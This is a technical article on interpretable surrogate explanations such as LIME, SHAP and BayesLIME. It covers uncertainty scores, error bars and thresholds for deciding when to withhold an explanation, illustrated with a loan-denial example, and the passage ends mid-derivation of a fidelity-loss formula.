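# When to Withhold a Simple Model's Explanation: Uncertainty Estimates for Interpretable Surrogates

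## Surrogate explanations and what it means to withhold one

An interpretable surrogate is a simple model, such as a short linear formula or a small decision tree, fitted to the outputs of a complex model to help people understand the reasons for them. The complex model, called the black box, may be a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred trees. Users can see its inputs and outputs, but the computation between them is too large to follow. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), US lenders typically use LIME or SHAP, two methods explained below, to choose the reasons they give rejected applicants. The clinical guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) presents LIME as a quick way to explain a single patient's prediction, but warns that small changes in its sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient.

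A surrogate is simpler than its black box, so it imitates the black box badly in some cases. Several research groups propose estimating when this happens and withholding the explanation in those cases. They disagree about which estimate to use.

### A denied loan

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a loan applicant with four risk factors: a short credit history, high utilization (much of the available credit already drawn), a past delinquency and several recent credit inquiries. The black box predicts the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the odds that the applicant fails to repay. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, each independently, while short history and high utilization add 4 only when they occur together. Correcting either the history or the utilization therefore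 removes the whole 4 and divides the odds of default by about 55, a larger reduction than correcting the delinquency or the inquiries alone would give.

A linear surrogate has one coefficient per factor and cannot represent an effect that occurs only when factors are present together, so it has to split the 4 among separate coefficients. Fitting LIME to this black box at its standard setting gives coefficients of 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries and about 2.4 for each of the other two. A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If the utilization entry was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, and the error that contributed most to the denial would stay on file.

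Shanklin and colleagues built the example for a different method, which splits the joint effect 2 and 2, and they do not go so far as to call the split a mistake. If either factor alone were enough to trigger the penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, so a rule based on single corrections would credit neither. But the notice is partly meant to help people find errors, and for that purpose the surrogate gives the wrong main reason.

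The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on credit denials, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe" the factors it actually scored, and forbids leaving out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. The bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and the rule changed in 2026, but Shanklin and colleagues note that lenders must still give accurate reasons.

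How often surrogates go wrong in lending depends a lot on the black box. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, asked for four drivers of each denial for 3,000 credit card applicants whom a model would have rejected. Tools built on LIME did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Tools that ranked features by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign also did poorly, so some of the errors may come from how a tool picks reasons from the numbers. That wouldn't explain all of them, since one of the LIME versions did use the sign. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) gives a cruder measure. It used LIME explanations as prediction rules and reported false positive rates, the share of the model's negative cases in which the rule predicted a positive. The rates were 19.78% on credit data from FICO, 15.71% on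 the German Credit dataset and 3.33% on a third loan dataset.

### How a local surrogate works

A global surrogate imitates the black box over all inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only around one input. People use local surrogates because a small region is easier to imitate. In a toy example from *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), a decision tree with seven leaves agrees with the black box on 92% of a grid covering all the data. On a smaller region, a tree of that size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could match the 92%, but the explanation would cover fewer cases.

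LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is the standard local method. It generates perturbations, which are artificial inputs made by altering the real one, and queries the black box on each. It weights each perturbation by its closeness to the real input and then fits a linear formula to the black box's answers. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, the fit minimizes

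$$\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\left[f(z) - \phi^\top z\right]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input to explain, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of perturbations, $f$ is the black box, and $\phi$ is the list of coefficients that serves as the explanation. The term in brackets, which is squared, is the gap between the black box and the surrogate at one perturbation. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from $x$ grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. Implementations add a small penalty on the coefficients and often keep only a few features.

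In the loan case, the explanation depends heavily on $\sigma$, even when the applicant and the black box stay the same. We code each factor as 1 where a perturbation keeps the applicant's value and 0 where it takes an approved applicant's value, which gives sixteen combinations. We query each once, include a constant term in the formula, and let $D^2$ be the number of factors changed, so that every change multiplies the weight by $r = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$. The coefficient on short history is then $4/(1+r)$, because $1/(1+r)$ is the weighted share of perturbations in which high utilization is still present to complete the pair. LIME's standard width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is 1.5 for four factors, so $r$ is 0.64 and the coefficient is 2.4. At widths below about 1.4, history and utilization overtake inquiries. Below about 0.95, they also overtake delinquency,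 and the notice changes completely.

This can happen beyond one contrived example. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME on tabular data, proves that when the black box is linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to its true slopes. But it also shows from the same formulas that changing one parameter of LIME can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

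KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 work on SHAP, is the same regression with other weights. If $d$ is the number of features and $|z|$ the number that a perturbation keeps, then

$$\pi_x(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}.$$

With four features, perturbations that keep one or three features get a weight of 0.25, and those that keep two get 0.125. The weight formula divides by zero when all or none are kept, so the method forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly in those two cases. The weights come from game theory and guarantee that the coefficients add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. They don't measure proximity, since a perturbation that keeps one feature counts as much as one that keeps three. For the loan, they give coefficients of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. With real data, the choice of weights and sampling can reorder the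 features further. In the credit-risk model of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP share eight of their top ten features over the whole dataset, yet LIME's first-ranked feature is SHAP's eleventh.

### What an explanation is about

A person who reads "delinquency: 3" may take it as a fact about the black box near this applicant, about the black box in general, or about borrowers. The objective above is meant to describe only the black box near this applicant, and it doesn't always do so. LIME's tabular version draws perturbations from the whole range of the data and relies on the weights to make the fit local. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) found that the resulting lines often followed the overall shape of the black box's decision boundary, so features with wide influence hid the ones that mattered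 locally. On a credit dataset, LIME's agreement with the black box close to the input averaged 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sampling around the nearest part of the boundary raised it to 0.85.

Generalizing from a local explanation is also risky. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted surrogates in smaller and smaller regions around one point, and one feature's coefficient changed from positive to negative. Neither sign is an error, because they describe regions of different sizes. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that the region in which a local formula holds often goes unstated, so the reader cannot tell whom else it applies to.

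A surrogate that matches the black box perfectly will also reproduce its mistakes. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) applied LIME to simulated data in which one feature was pure noise, and LIME gave that feature a large contribution. Either LIME had misread the model or the model had learned the noise, and we cannot tell which from the explanation alone. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider a rejected loan applicant whose LIME explanation gives the requested amount a positive effect, as if asking for more money improved the odds of approval. This is a good reason to think the black box is wrong somewhere near this applicant, but they argue that it is not sufficient grounds for overturning the rejection.

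### Fidelity, stability and uncertainty

Fidelity is agreement between the surrogate and the black box over a stated set of inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measures infidelity as the average squared gap between the two models' probabilities. If the black box returns 0.80 and 0.60 on two inputs and the surrogate returns 0.70 and 0.60, the average is 0.005. Both the choice of inputs and the averaging can change whether a surrogate is judged faithful. In the loan case, the LIME fit accounts for 88% of the weighted variation in the black box's output, which most people would call a good fit, but it still lists the wrong two reasons.

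Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input or the random sampling changes slightly. Burger explained 250 predictions of an income model, then redrew the perturbations from the same pool and explained each prediction again. The top feature changed for 20 of them (8%), while the average error against the black box stayed at 0.0064. Slack and colleagues report a starker case from COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, in which LIME gives contradictory feature importances with 100 perturbations and with 2,000. A stable explanation can still be a bad one, as with the loan surrogate, which used every possible combination and so gives the same misleading list each time it is rerun.

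*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) sets out the usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself. If 30 of every 100 applicants with identical records default, a lender can't tell whether the next one will, however many such records it collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge. A lender who has seen 3 defaults among 10 such applicants estimates the default rate at 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.14. With 300 defaults among 1,000 applicants, the standard error falls to about 0.014. The distinction matters for withholding because more data, or more perturbations, can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty in an explanation.

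Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. A method that gives each of 50 explanations a 0.8 chance of being good is calibrated at that level if about 40 of them are good. The Brier score grades individual forecasts and averages $(p-y)^2$ over cases, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. Burger connects the score to fidelity by showing that, if one treats the black box's probability as the truth, the surrogate's expected excess Brier score equals the squared gap between their probabilities. If the surrogate gives 0.5 where the black box gives 0.7, its expected score is 0.04 higher than the black box's.

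Expected calibration error sorts forecasts into $B$ groups of similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{frequency}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|,$$

with $n_b$ of the $n$ cases in group $b$. Take 60 explanations with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are good, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are good. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. A low value is easier to get than it sounds. If 70% of all explanations are good, a method that assigns 0.7 to every one of them has an expected calibration error of zero and gives no help whatever in deciding which to withhold. For that the numbers must also rank bad explanations apart from good ones.

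### A score, a threshold and two rates

Systems that decline to answer have a theory going back to C. K. Chow's work of 1970, which found the best rule for a classifier that knows the true probability of each class. Let every wrong answer cost 1 and every refusal cost $a$. Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost of one minus that class's probability, so the classifier should answer when

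$$\max_i P(i \mid x) \geq 1 - a$$

and refuse otherwise. If a refusal costs a fifth as much as an error, the rule is to answer only at 80% confidence or more. With two classes the larger probability is never below one half, so once a refusal costs half an error or more there is no point in refusing.

Real systems don't know the true probabilities, and often nobody can put a price on a refusal. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the usual substitute, which is to compute a score for each case and compare it with a threshold. For explanations, call this number the withholding score $u(x)$, with high values meaning more doubt, and show the explanation only if $u(x) \leq t$. Two rates then describe the result:

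$$\text{answer rate} = P(u(x) \leq t), \qquad \text{failure rate among shown} = P(\text{bad} \mid u(x) \leq t).$$

Researchers who study abstention call the answer rate "coverage" and the failure rate "selective risk". But Poyiadzi and colleagues use "coverage" for the size of a surrogate's region, and statisticians use it for how often an interval contains the true value, so "answer rate" is less ambiguous.

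Here are ten invented cases with four thresholds, from showing everything on the left to the strictest on the right.

| Case | Score $u$ | Explanation | $t=1.00$ | $t=0.70$ | $t=0.50$ | $t=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | good | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| B | 0.10 | good | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| C | 0.15 | good | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| D | 0.20 | good | shown | shown | shown | shown |
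| E | 0.30 | bad | shown | shown | shown | – |
| F | 0.35 | good | shown | shown | shown | – |
| G | 0.45 | good | shown | shown | shown | – |
| H | 0.60 | bad | shown | shown | – | – |
| I | 0.75 | bad | shown | – | – | – |
| J | 0.90 | bad | shown | – | – | – |
| Answer rate | | | 100% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Failure rate among shown | | | 40% | 25% | 14% | 0% |

The failure rate falls from 40% to zero, but the strictest setting also withholds the explanations for F and G, which were fine. Tightening the threshold does not always lower the failure rate. A threshold of 0.32 would show five explanations, one of them bad. That failure rate of 20% is worse than at 0.50, because the score ranks E as safer than F and G. Zero failures in four cases is also weak evidence, because even if half of such explanations were bad, four in a row would be good one time in sixteen.

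In practice, people choose the threshold $t$ either by fixing the highest failure rate they will tolerate and showing as many explanations as that allows, or by fixing the answer rate and minimizing failures. To show 70% of explanations, they set $t$ at the 70th percentile of the scores on a calibration set (records held out from training for this purpose).

Filling in the "good" and "bad" column requires deciding what makes an explanation good. Shanklin and colleagues compare three published tests of faithfulness and show that any two of them rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. A failure rate therefore means little until failure is defined. If the standard is agreement with the black box, a lender can check an explanation sooner than a prediction, because it can query the black box today but may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Explanations lose this advantage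 if they are judged against the truth about borrowers instead.

### Three things a system can hold back

If a system withholds only the explanation, its prediction still takes effect. A rejected loan applicant would not be told why, which a US lender may not do because the law entitles applicants to specific reasons. If the system also withholds the prediction, the doubtful case gets no automatic decision. This is safer if the explanation failed because the black box's output is erratic near this input, but wasteful if the black box is reliable and its output is just too curved for a linear surrogate to fit.

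The remaining option is to hand the case to a person. Ruggieri and Pugnana survey this approach, called "learning to defer", in which the designer accounts for the person's errors and the cost of their time and usually caps the share of cases they receive. A lender that hands a loan application to a person must still explain a denial. Under the CFPB's interpretation, if an application falls in a gray band of the scoring system and a loan officer then denies it, the stated reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

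The best-known official statement of the general idea is the "knowledge limits" principle in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this principle, a system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. The principle concerns predictions, and the document treats the accuracy of explanations as a separate principle. Withholding an explanation while still giving the prediction therefore goes beyond the wording of the "knowledge limits" principle.

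The score could come from several sources. Slack and colleagues compute error bars for the surrogate's coefficients with a Bayesian version of LIME, and wide bars would be the signal to withhold. Burger's measurements suggest querying the black box on fresh inputs and using its disagreement with the surrogate as the score. Another approach is to ignore the surrogate and withhold the explanation wherever the black box had too little training data near the input. Hybrid models let the simple model make the prediction wherever it is reliable, so in those cases there is no second model for the explanation to misrepresent. Other researchers would withhold nothing and instead show the reader the uncertainty or repair the explanation.

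## Withholding by the surrogate's own error bars

LIME fits its coefficients to a random sample of perturbations, so they are estimates that would change with another sample. Several research groups compute an interval for each coefficient to measure this uncertainty. A system could then show the explanation when the intervals are narrow and withhold it when they are wide.

This approach has several advantages. The intervals take little extra computation because they come from queries that the surrogate needs anyway. They also show when an explanation rests on too little sampling. In the COMPAS case, where LIME gave conflicting explanations at 100 and 2,000 perturbations, Slack and colleagues found that the intervals overlapped at 100, so a careful reader would not have named a leading feature. At 2,000, they were narrow enough to put being female clearly first. When an interval is too wide,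 more queries to the black box can narrow it.

A denial notice lists reasons in order, so the ranking may matter more than the coefficients. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test the ranking directly in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. They take the top-scoring feature and compute, for each other feature, a p-value for the hypothesis that the other feature's true score is at least as high. They verify the top feature only if the largest of these p-values is below a chosen error rate, then move to the next feature and stop at the first failure. Another version keeps sampling until it has verified the top few features, and returns "Failed to verify" if it reaches its sampling limit first.

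This withholding rule guarantees, under approximate assumptions of normality and independence, that a verified ranking will differ from the unlimited-sampling ranking no more often than the chosen error rate allows. Goldwasser and Hooker checked this for SHAP on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input, and the error rate never exceeded the limit. But the rule can leave many inputs without a verified ranking. On German Credit, with the limit set at 5%, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

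### How BayesLIME computes its intervals

The best-known version of the idea is BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues first posted in 2020 together with its SHAP counterpart, BayesSHAP. They model the black box's answer at a perturbation $z$ as a linear formula plus an error:

$$f(z) = \phi^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ \tau^2/\pi_x(z)\right).$$

The proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$ is in the denominator, so the model allows large errors far from the input and only small ones close to it. The unknown $\tau^2$ sets the overall size of the errors. Slack and colleagues write it as $\sigma^2$, but $\sigma$ already stands for LIME's width here. Before any queries, they assume the coefficients are centered on zero with variance $\tau^2$, and they give $\tau^2$ a prior so weak that it has practically no influence.

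With these choices, the posterior (the distribution of the coefficients given the black box's answers) follows from matrix algebra and needs no simulation. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row for each of $N$ perturbations, $\Pi$ the diagonal matrix of weights and $Y$ the list of answers. Then

$$V = (Z^\top \Pi Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top \Pi\, Y,$$

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\left(f(z_i) - \hat\phi^\top z_i\right)^2 + \hat\phi^\top\hat\phi\right].$$

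The center of the posterior, $\hat\phi$, is the explanation LIME would have given from the same perturbations. BayesLIME leaves it alone and adds the uncertainty. The quantity $s^2$ is the average weighted squared mismatch between surrogate and black box, plus a term that fades as $N$ grows. Each coefficient follows a Student's t distribution, which is close to normal for 100 perturbations or more, so its 95% interval is about

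$$\hat\phi_j \pm 1.96\, s\sqrt{V_{jj}}.$$

BayesSHAP uses the same algebra with KernelSHAP's weights.

The method also scores fit separately. Slack and colleagues derive the posterior distribution of the error $\epsilon$ and use its density at zero, which is about $0.4/s$, as the score. If $s^2$ is 0.05, the density is 1.8, and if $s^2$ is 0.01, it is 4.0. A higher density means a better fit, but it can exceed 1 and is not the probability that the explanation is right. For a given number of perturbations, ranking explanations by this score gives the same order as ranking them by $s^2$, from lowest to highest.

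### Perturbations-to-go

Slack and colleagues also estimate how many more queries an explanation needs before its intervals are tight enough. They assume that each feature is present in half of the perturbations, which gives it a variance of 1/4. With an average weight of $\bar\pi$, the variance of a coefficient is then about $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to a target $W$ and solving for $N$ gives the number still to go after $S$ seed perturbations:

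$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S.$$

Suppose 100 seed perturbations give $s^2 = 0.05$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, and the target is $W = 0.1$ at 95% confidence. The fraction is $0.2/0.0013$, or about 154, so the explanation needs 54 more perturbations. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is 1.96 standard deviations, the distance from the center to one end. The interval is therefore 0.2 wide after 154 perturbations. A user who wants a total width of 0.1 has to enter 0.05, which requires 515 perturbations beyond the 100 seeds.

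A lender can compute $G$ before running the queries, so it could use $G$ as the withholding score. Slack and colleagues tested the estimate on images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 seed perturbations. The estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones, and the resulting intervals were close to the requested size. With a cap of 1,000 queries per case, a system could immediately withhold explanations for cases estimated to need more.

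### What the intervals get right

Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the coefficients from 10,000 perturbations. An accurate 95% interval should contain the coefficient 95% of the time.

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet photographs (four classes) | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
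| MNIST handwritten digits (seven digits) | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME does well, but BayesSHAP is overconfident on both tabular datasets. On COMPAS, its intervals miss 12% of the time, more than twice as often as they should. The results also depend on weak priors. With a strong prior that the errors are tiny, BayesLIME's interval coverage on the digit 4 fell to 72.2%.

The reference values in this test are also LIME or SHAP coefficients, computed with 100 times as many perturbations. The test therefore shows that the intervals are calibrated to the best linear fit under the method's own weights, but it doesn't compare that fit with the black box. In the loan case, an interval around LIME's misleading 2.4 for short history would count as a success.

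### Tight intervals around a bad fit

Slack and colleagues state the difficulty themselves, in a proposition about the limit as the number of perturbations $N$ goes to infinity. The uncertainty in the coefficients goes to zero, because $V_{jj}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. But the variance of the error term converges to the squared bias of the linear model, which measures the part of the black box that no linear formula can match.

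Their proof that the coefficients converge to the "true" ones treats the black box as a linear formula plus errors that average out to zero. But a black box is usually deterministic, so these errors are the curvature that the surrogate misses. More queries average out their effect on the coefficients, but the formula still misses the same curvature.

The loan surrogate shows how more sampling can lead a lender to send a misleading notice. With LIME's standard width, 1,000 random perturbations and a constant term in the formula, the BayesLIME intervals are about 3.00 ± 0.12 for delinquency, 2.50 ± 0.12 for inquiries and 2.44 ± 0.12 for each of history and utilization. A lender that can list only two reasons can't tell which factor should come second, and a sensible rule would withhold the notice. With 20,000 perturbations, the margins shrink to 0.03 and the intervals for inquiries and history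 no longer overlap, so the lender sends the misleading notice, listing delinquency and inquiries. Goldwasser and Hooker's sample-size formula is less demanding and would require only about 7,400 perturbations to verify the same list.

Interval width is most defensible as a withholding score when every case gets the same number of perturbations, fixed in advance. A deterministic black box has no noise of its own, so at a fixed $N$ the intervals are wide mainly because the surrogate fits badly. If the loan's four effects were purely additive, the margins of 0.12 would almost vanish. Slack and colleagues tested a function made of four different linear pieces and found that explanations with tighter intervals were closer to the true coefficients. Interval width stops being useful for withholding if the system keeps sampling until the intervals are tight, because every case then passes eventually.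 With perturbations-to-go, a bad fit shows in $G$ but no longer in the final width.

The other reply is that the error term exists for this purpose. It does not improve with more queries, and in the loan case it settles at $s^2 = 0.41$, a density at zero of 0.62. A lender could set a threshold on that density, but choosing one is hard because the density depends on the units of the black box's output. It also doesn't show whether the misfit changes the reasons. Suppose delinquency added 8 and inquiries 6, with the same joint effect of 4. The mismatch and the density would be the same, but delinquency and inquiries would now be the right two reasons.

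A study with 31 people provides some evidence for the error term. For each of 15 digit images, Slack and colleagues generated explanations with between 3 and about 3,000 perturbations and picked the best one, either by LIME's usual fidelity measure or by the density at zero. They then masked the features that the chosen explanation ranked highest and asked people to name the digit. People failed 25.7% of the time with the fidelity measure and 30.7% with the density, which suggests that the explanations picked by density identified more informative features. The reported standard error of 0.003 doesn't fit the p-value of 0.028, so one of them is probably a misprint. The study also chose among explanations of the same image, whereas withholding requires a score that is comparable across cases.

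Other evidence is less encouraging. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studied the effect of grouping numerical features into bins and found that LIME's measure of local fit stayed almost constant across conditions in which the explanations differed. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, used a stricter test, measuring how much the black box's output varies among inputs that the explanation scores the same as the one being explained. Across different numbers of perturbations, LIME did worse on this test than linear explanations that had to reproduce the black box's output exactly at the input. LIME sometimes had the lower average error, so a threshold on average error could favor the explanation that does worse on the stricter test. Another problem is that BayesLIME computes $s^2$ on the perturbations it used for fitting, whereas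 Burger measures disagreement on fresh ones.

### Disagreement among repeated explanations

Rerunning LIME and comparing the results gets at the same sampling uncertainty without a Bayesian model. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, fit many surrogates to resampled perturbations, turn each into a ranking of features and measure how well the rankings agree. They call this ordinal consensus, and they want users to have the option of rejecting an explanation that is too uncertain. One of their measures is Kendall's coefficient of concordance. For $K$ rankings of $M$ features, where $R_j$ is the sum of the ranks that feature $j$ receives and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, it is

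$$A = \frac{12\sum_{j}(R_j - \bar R)^2}{K^2(M^3 - M)}.$$

Suppose one surrogate ranks the loan factors in the order delinquency, inquiries, history, utilization. A second surrogate gives the same order but with the last two swapped, and a third gives the first surrogate's order with the middle two swapped. The rank sums are 3, 7, 9 and 11, and $A$ is 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Schulz and colleagues found that using more perturbations per surrogate raised agreement. Adding more surrogates didn't raise it, but did make the estimate of it steadier. Their method can also account for uncertainty about the black box, which BayesLIME's intervals leave out. To do this, they use an ensemble of five neural networks as the black box and take each answer from a randomly chosen member, so the rankings differ where the networks disagree. Their experiments covered only images and film reviews,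 and they did not test whether the explanations a user would reject were worse.

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, used a small table, the Pima diabetes dataset of 768 patient records. They found that inputs fell into two groups, one where repeated explanations hardly differed and one where they clearly did. The difference was related to the decision boundary, the surface where the black box's predicted class changes. LIME keeps describing the same part of the boundary if one boundary point is clearly the nearest, but each run may describe a different part if several points are about equally near. Madaan and colleagues therefore predict that an input's explanation is stable if its second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% farther away than its nearest.

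The results of Madaan and colleagues can be read as a withholding rule, where an explanation is "bad" if its reruns disagree. For LIME, 31% of all explanations were bad. Showing only those predicted to be stable lowers the failure rate, the share of shown explanations that are bad, to 3%, at an answer rate of 69%. For KernelSHAP, the failure rate falls from 43% to 16%, at an answer rate of 63%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the cutoff for "bad" after looking at the distribution of disagreement. The search for boundary points also used 100,000 samples, and a lender could use that much computation to rerun LIME many times instead.

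Madaan and colleagues also found that LIME's explanations disagreed more when the black box was more complex, which supports the idea that disagreement carries some information about misfit. But two standard measures of agreement gave opposite results on the diabetes data. BayesLIME was far less consistent than LIME by Kendall's coefficient but more consistent by Fleiss' kappa.

Runs that agree perfectly can still all repeat the same error, as in the loan case. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) argues that existing methods consider only uncertainty about how well the explainer approximates the black box, and it adds a term for how complicated the decision boundary is.

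### Choosing perturbations for information

When the number of queries must be kept small, BayesLIME has an option, focused sampling, for choosing the ones that narrow the intervals most. It draws a batch of candidate perturbations and favors those where the surrogate's prediction is least certain, meaning those with a large $z^\top V z$. On photographs of French bulldogs, the fit score settled within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling.

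Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, object that this rule ignores how close a candidate is to the input, so it can waste queries on distant points that barely count in the fit. Their method, EAGLE, picks the candidate that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients the most. They show that the expected reduction is

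$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \pi_x(z)\, z^\top V z\right),$$

so the best candidate is the one with the largest $\pi_x(z)\, z^\top V z$. Take a nearby candidate with weight 0.9 and $z^\top V z = 0.5$, and a distant one with weight 0.2 and $z^\top V z = 2$. Focused sampling prefers the distant one. EAGLE scores them 0.45 and 0.40 and takes the nearby one.

Chugh and colleagues compared the methods on random forests with 500 queries per explanation. The table shows the average overlap between the top five features in repeated runs, where 1 means the five were the same in every run.

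| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Adult income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| MAGIC telescope | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 |

EAGLE is the most consistent of the three, although a method that uses small decision trees as surrogates did better on COMPAS, at 0.834. BayesLIME is no more consistent than LIME. Slack and colleagues reported that their methods were 53% more stable on average, but they measured stability differently. They compared explanations of neighboring inputs, whereas Chugh and colleagues reran the explanation of the same input.

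Across these four datasets and two image datasets, EAGLE needed 22% to 38% fewer queries than BayesLIME to shrink the posterior uncertainty by the same amount. An advantage is expected here because EAGLE optimizes this quantity. On a measure of whether signs and rankings stay the same between runs, it needed 52% to 88% fewer queries. But an explanation on COMPAS took EAGLE 8.2 seconds to compute, compared with 14.6 for BayesLIME and 0.11 for LIME. If the black box is as quick to query as a random forest on a small table, a lender could run LIME about 70 times in the time EAGLE takes to run once. Choosing queries carefully is worthwhile mainly when each query is slow or costs money.

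EAGLE also does not address misfit. In its linear model, the uncertainty about the coefficients depends on where the perturbations lie, not on the black box's outputs. Given the same candidates, EAGLE would make the same queries for a linear black box as for a sharply curved one. The accuracy guarantee that Chugh and colleagues prove also assumes that the black box is linear apart from random noise.

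### The choice of neighborhood

All of these intervals are computed for a fixed LIME width $\sigma$, but in the loan case the ranking depends on that width. At a width of 0.9, 20,000 perturbations give 3.10 ± 0.02 for history and for utilization, 3.00 ± 0.02 for delinquency and 2.50 ± 0.02 for inquiries, which reverses the ranking at the standard width. The lender gets two incompatible notices, both with tight intervals, and the intervals don't help it choose between them.

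There is no accepted rule for setting the width. *Green LIME* (2025) says the question is still under discussion, and that picking a reasonable width is difficult or even impossible when the shape of the black box's decision surface is unclear. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists the choice among LIME's main weaknesses. A lender could refit the surrogate at several plausible widths and withhold the notice if the leading reasons change. This would withhold the notice in the loan case, but it would also withhold explanations from applicants for whom one of the widths is clearly right.

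*Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) studies the same problem for surrogates that give rules, such as "if utilization is above 80%, deny". A rule that holds around one applicant may also cover a neighbor whose own rule gives the opposite answer. The paper's score checks an input's rule for contradictions with the rules of its $k$ nearest records. It weights each contradiction by how many of these records both rules cover, with somewhat more weight if the rules use the same features, and averages over the $k$ neighbors. If one of ten neighbors has a contradictory rule with a weighted overlap of 0.32, the score is 0.032.

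Bobek and Mozolewski use the score to repair rules, adding a condition to narrow a rule where it conflicts with another. On six small tabular datasets, this reduced the average score by 10.6%, while the F1 score, which measures how well the rules predict real outcomes, changed by only 0.1%. A lender who monitors only accuracy would therefore miss such contradictions. The improvement was much larger in a coal-mining case, where they checked rules for a cutting machine's operating state against rules written by experts. The score fell by 69% and F1 rose by 15%. They did not test the score as a reason to withhold an explanation. The score also depends on a neighborhood of its own, since the user has to choose $k$.

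## Withholding by measured disagreement with the black box

The most direct test of a surrogate is to compare its outputs with the black box's on new inputs and withhold the explanation if they differ too much. Unlike the error bars, this difference does not vanish with more sampling, because it includes the error from curvature that the surrogate misses.

### Fidelity loss and Target-Model Skill

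Burger calls the average squared gap between the two models a fidelity loss,

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[(g(X)-f(X))^2\right],$$

where $f$ is the black box and $g$ the surrogate. The evaluation distribution $\mu$ sets which inputs count and how much. It need not be the distribution that supplied the perturbations for fitting.

As noted earlier, the squared gap is also the surrogate's expected excess Brier score if the black box is right. The reason is that, when the outcome $Y$ is 1 with probability $f$ and 0 otherwise,

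$$\mathbb{E}[(g-Y)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2] = (g^2-2gf+f)-(f-f^2) = (g-f)^2.$$

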